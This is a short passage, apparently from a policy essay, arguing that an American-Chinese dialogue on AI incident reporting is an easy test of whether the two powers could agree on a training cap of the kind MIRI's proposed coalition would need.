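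Whether the leading powers will accept limits is harder to study in advance, but the new American-Chinese dialogue offers an easy test. The two governments could agree which incidents they must report through the channel and how quickly. If they can't agree on that, they are unlikely to agree on a training cap, and the kind of coalition MIRI wants would lack its two essential members.
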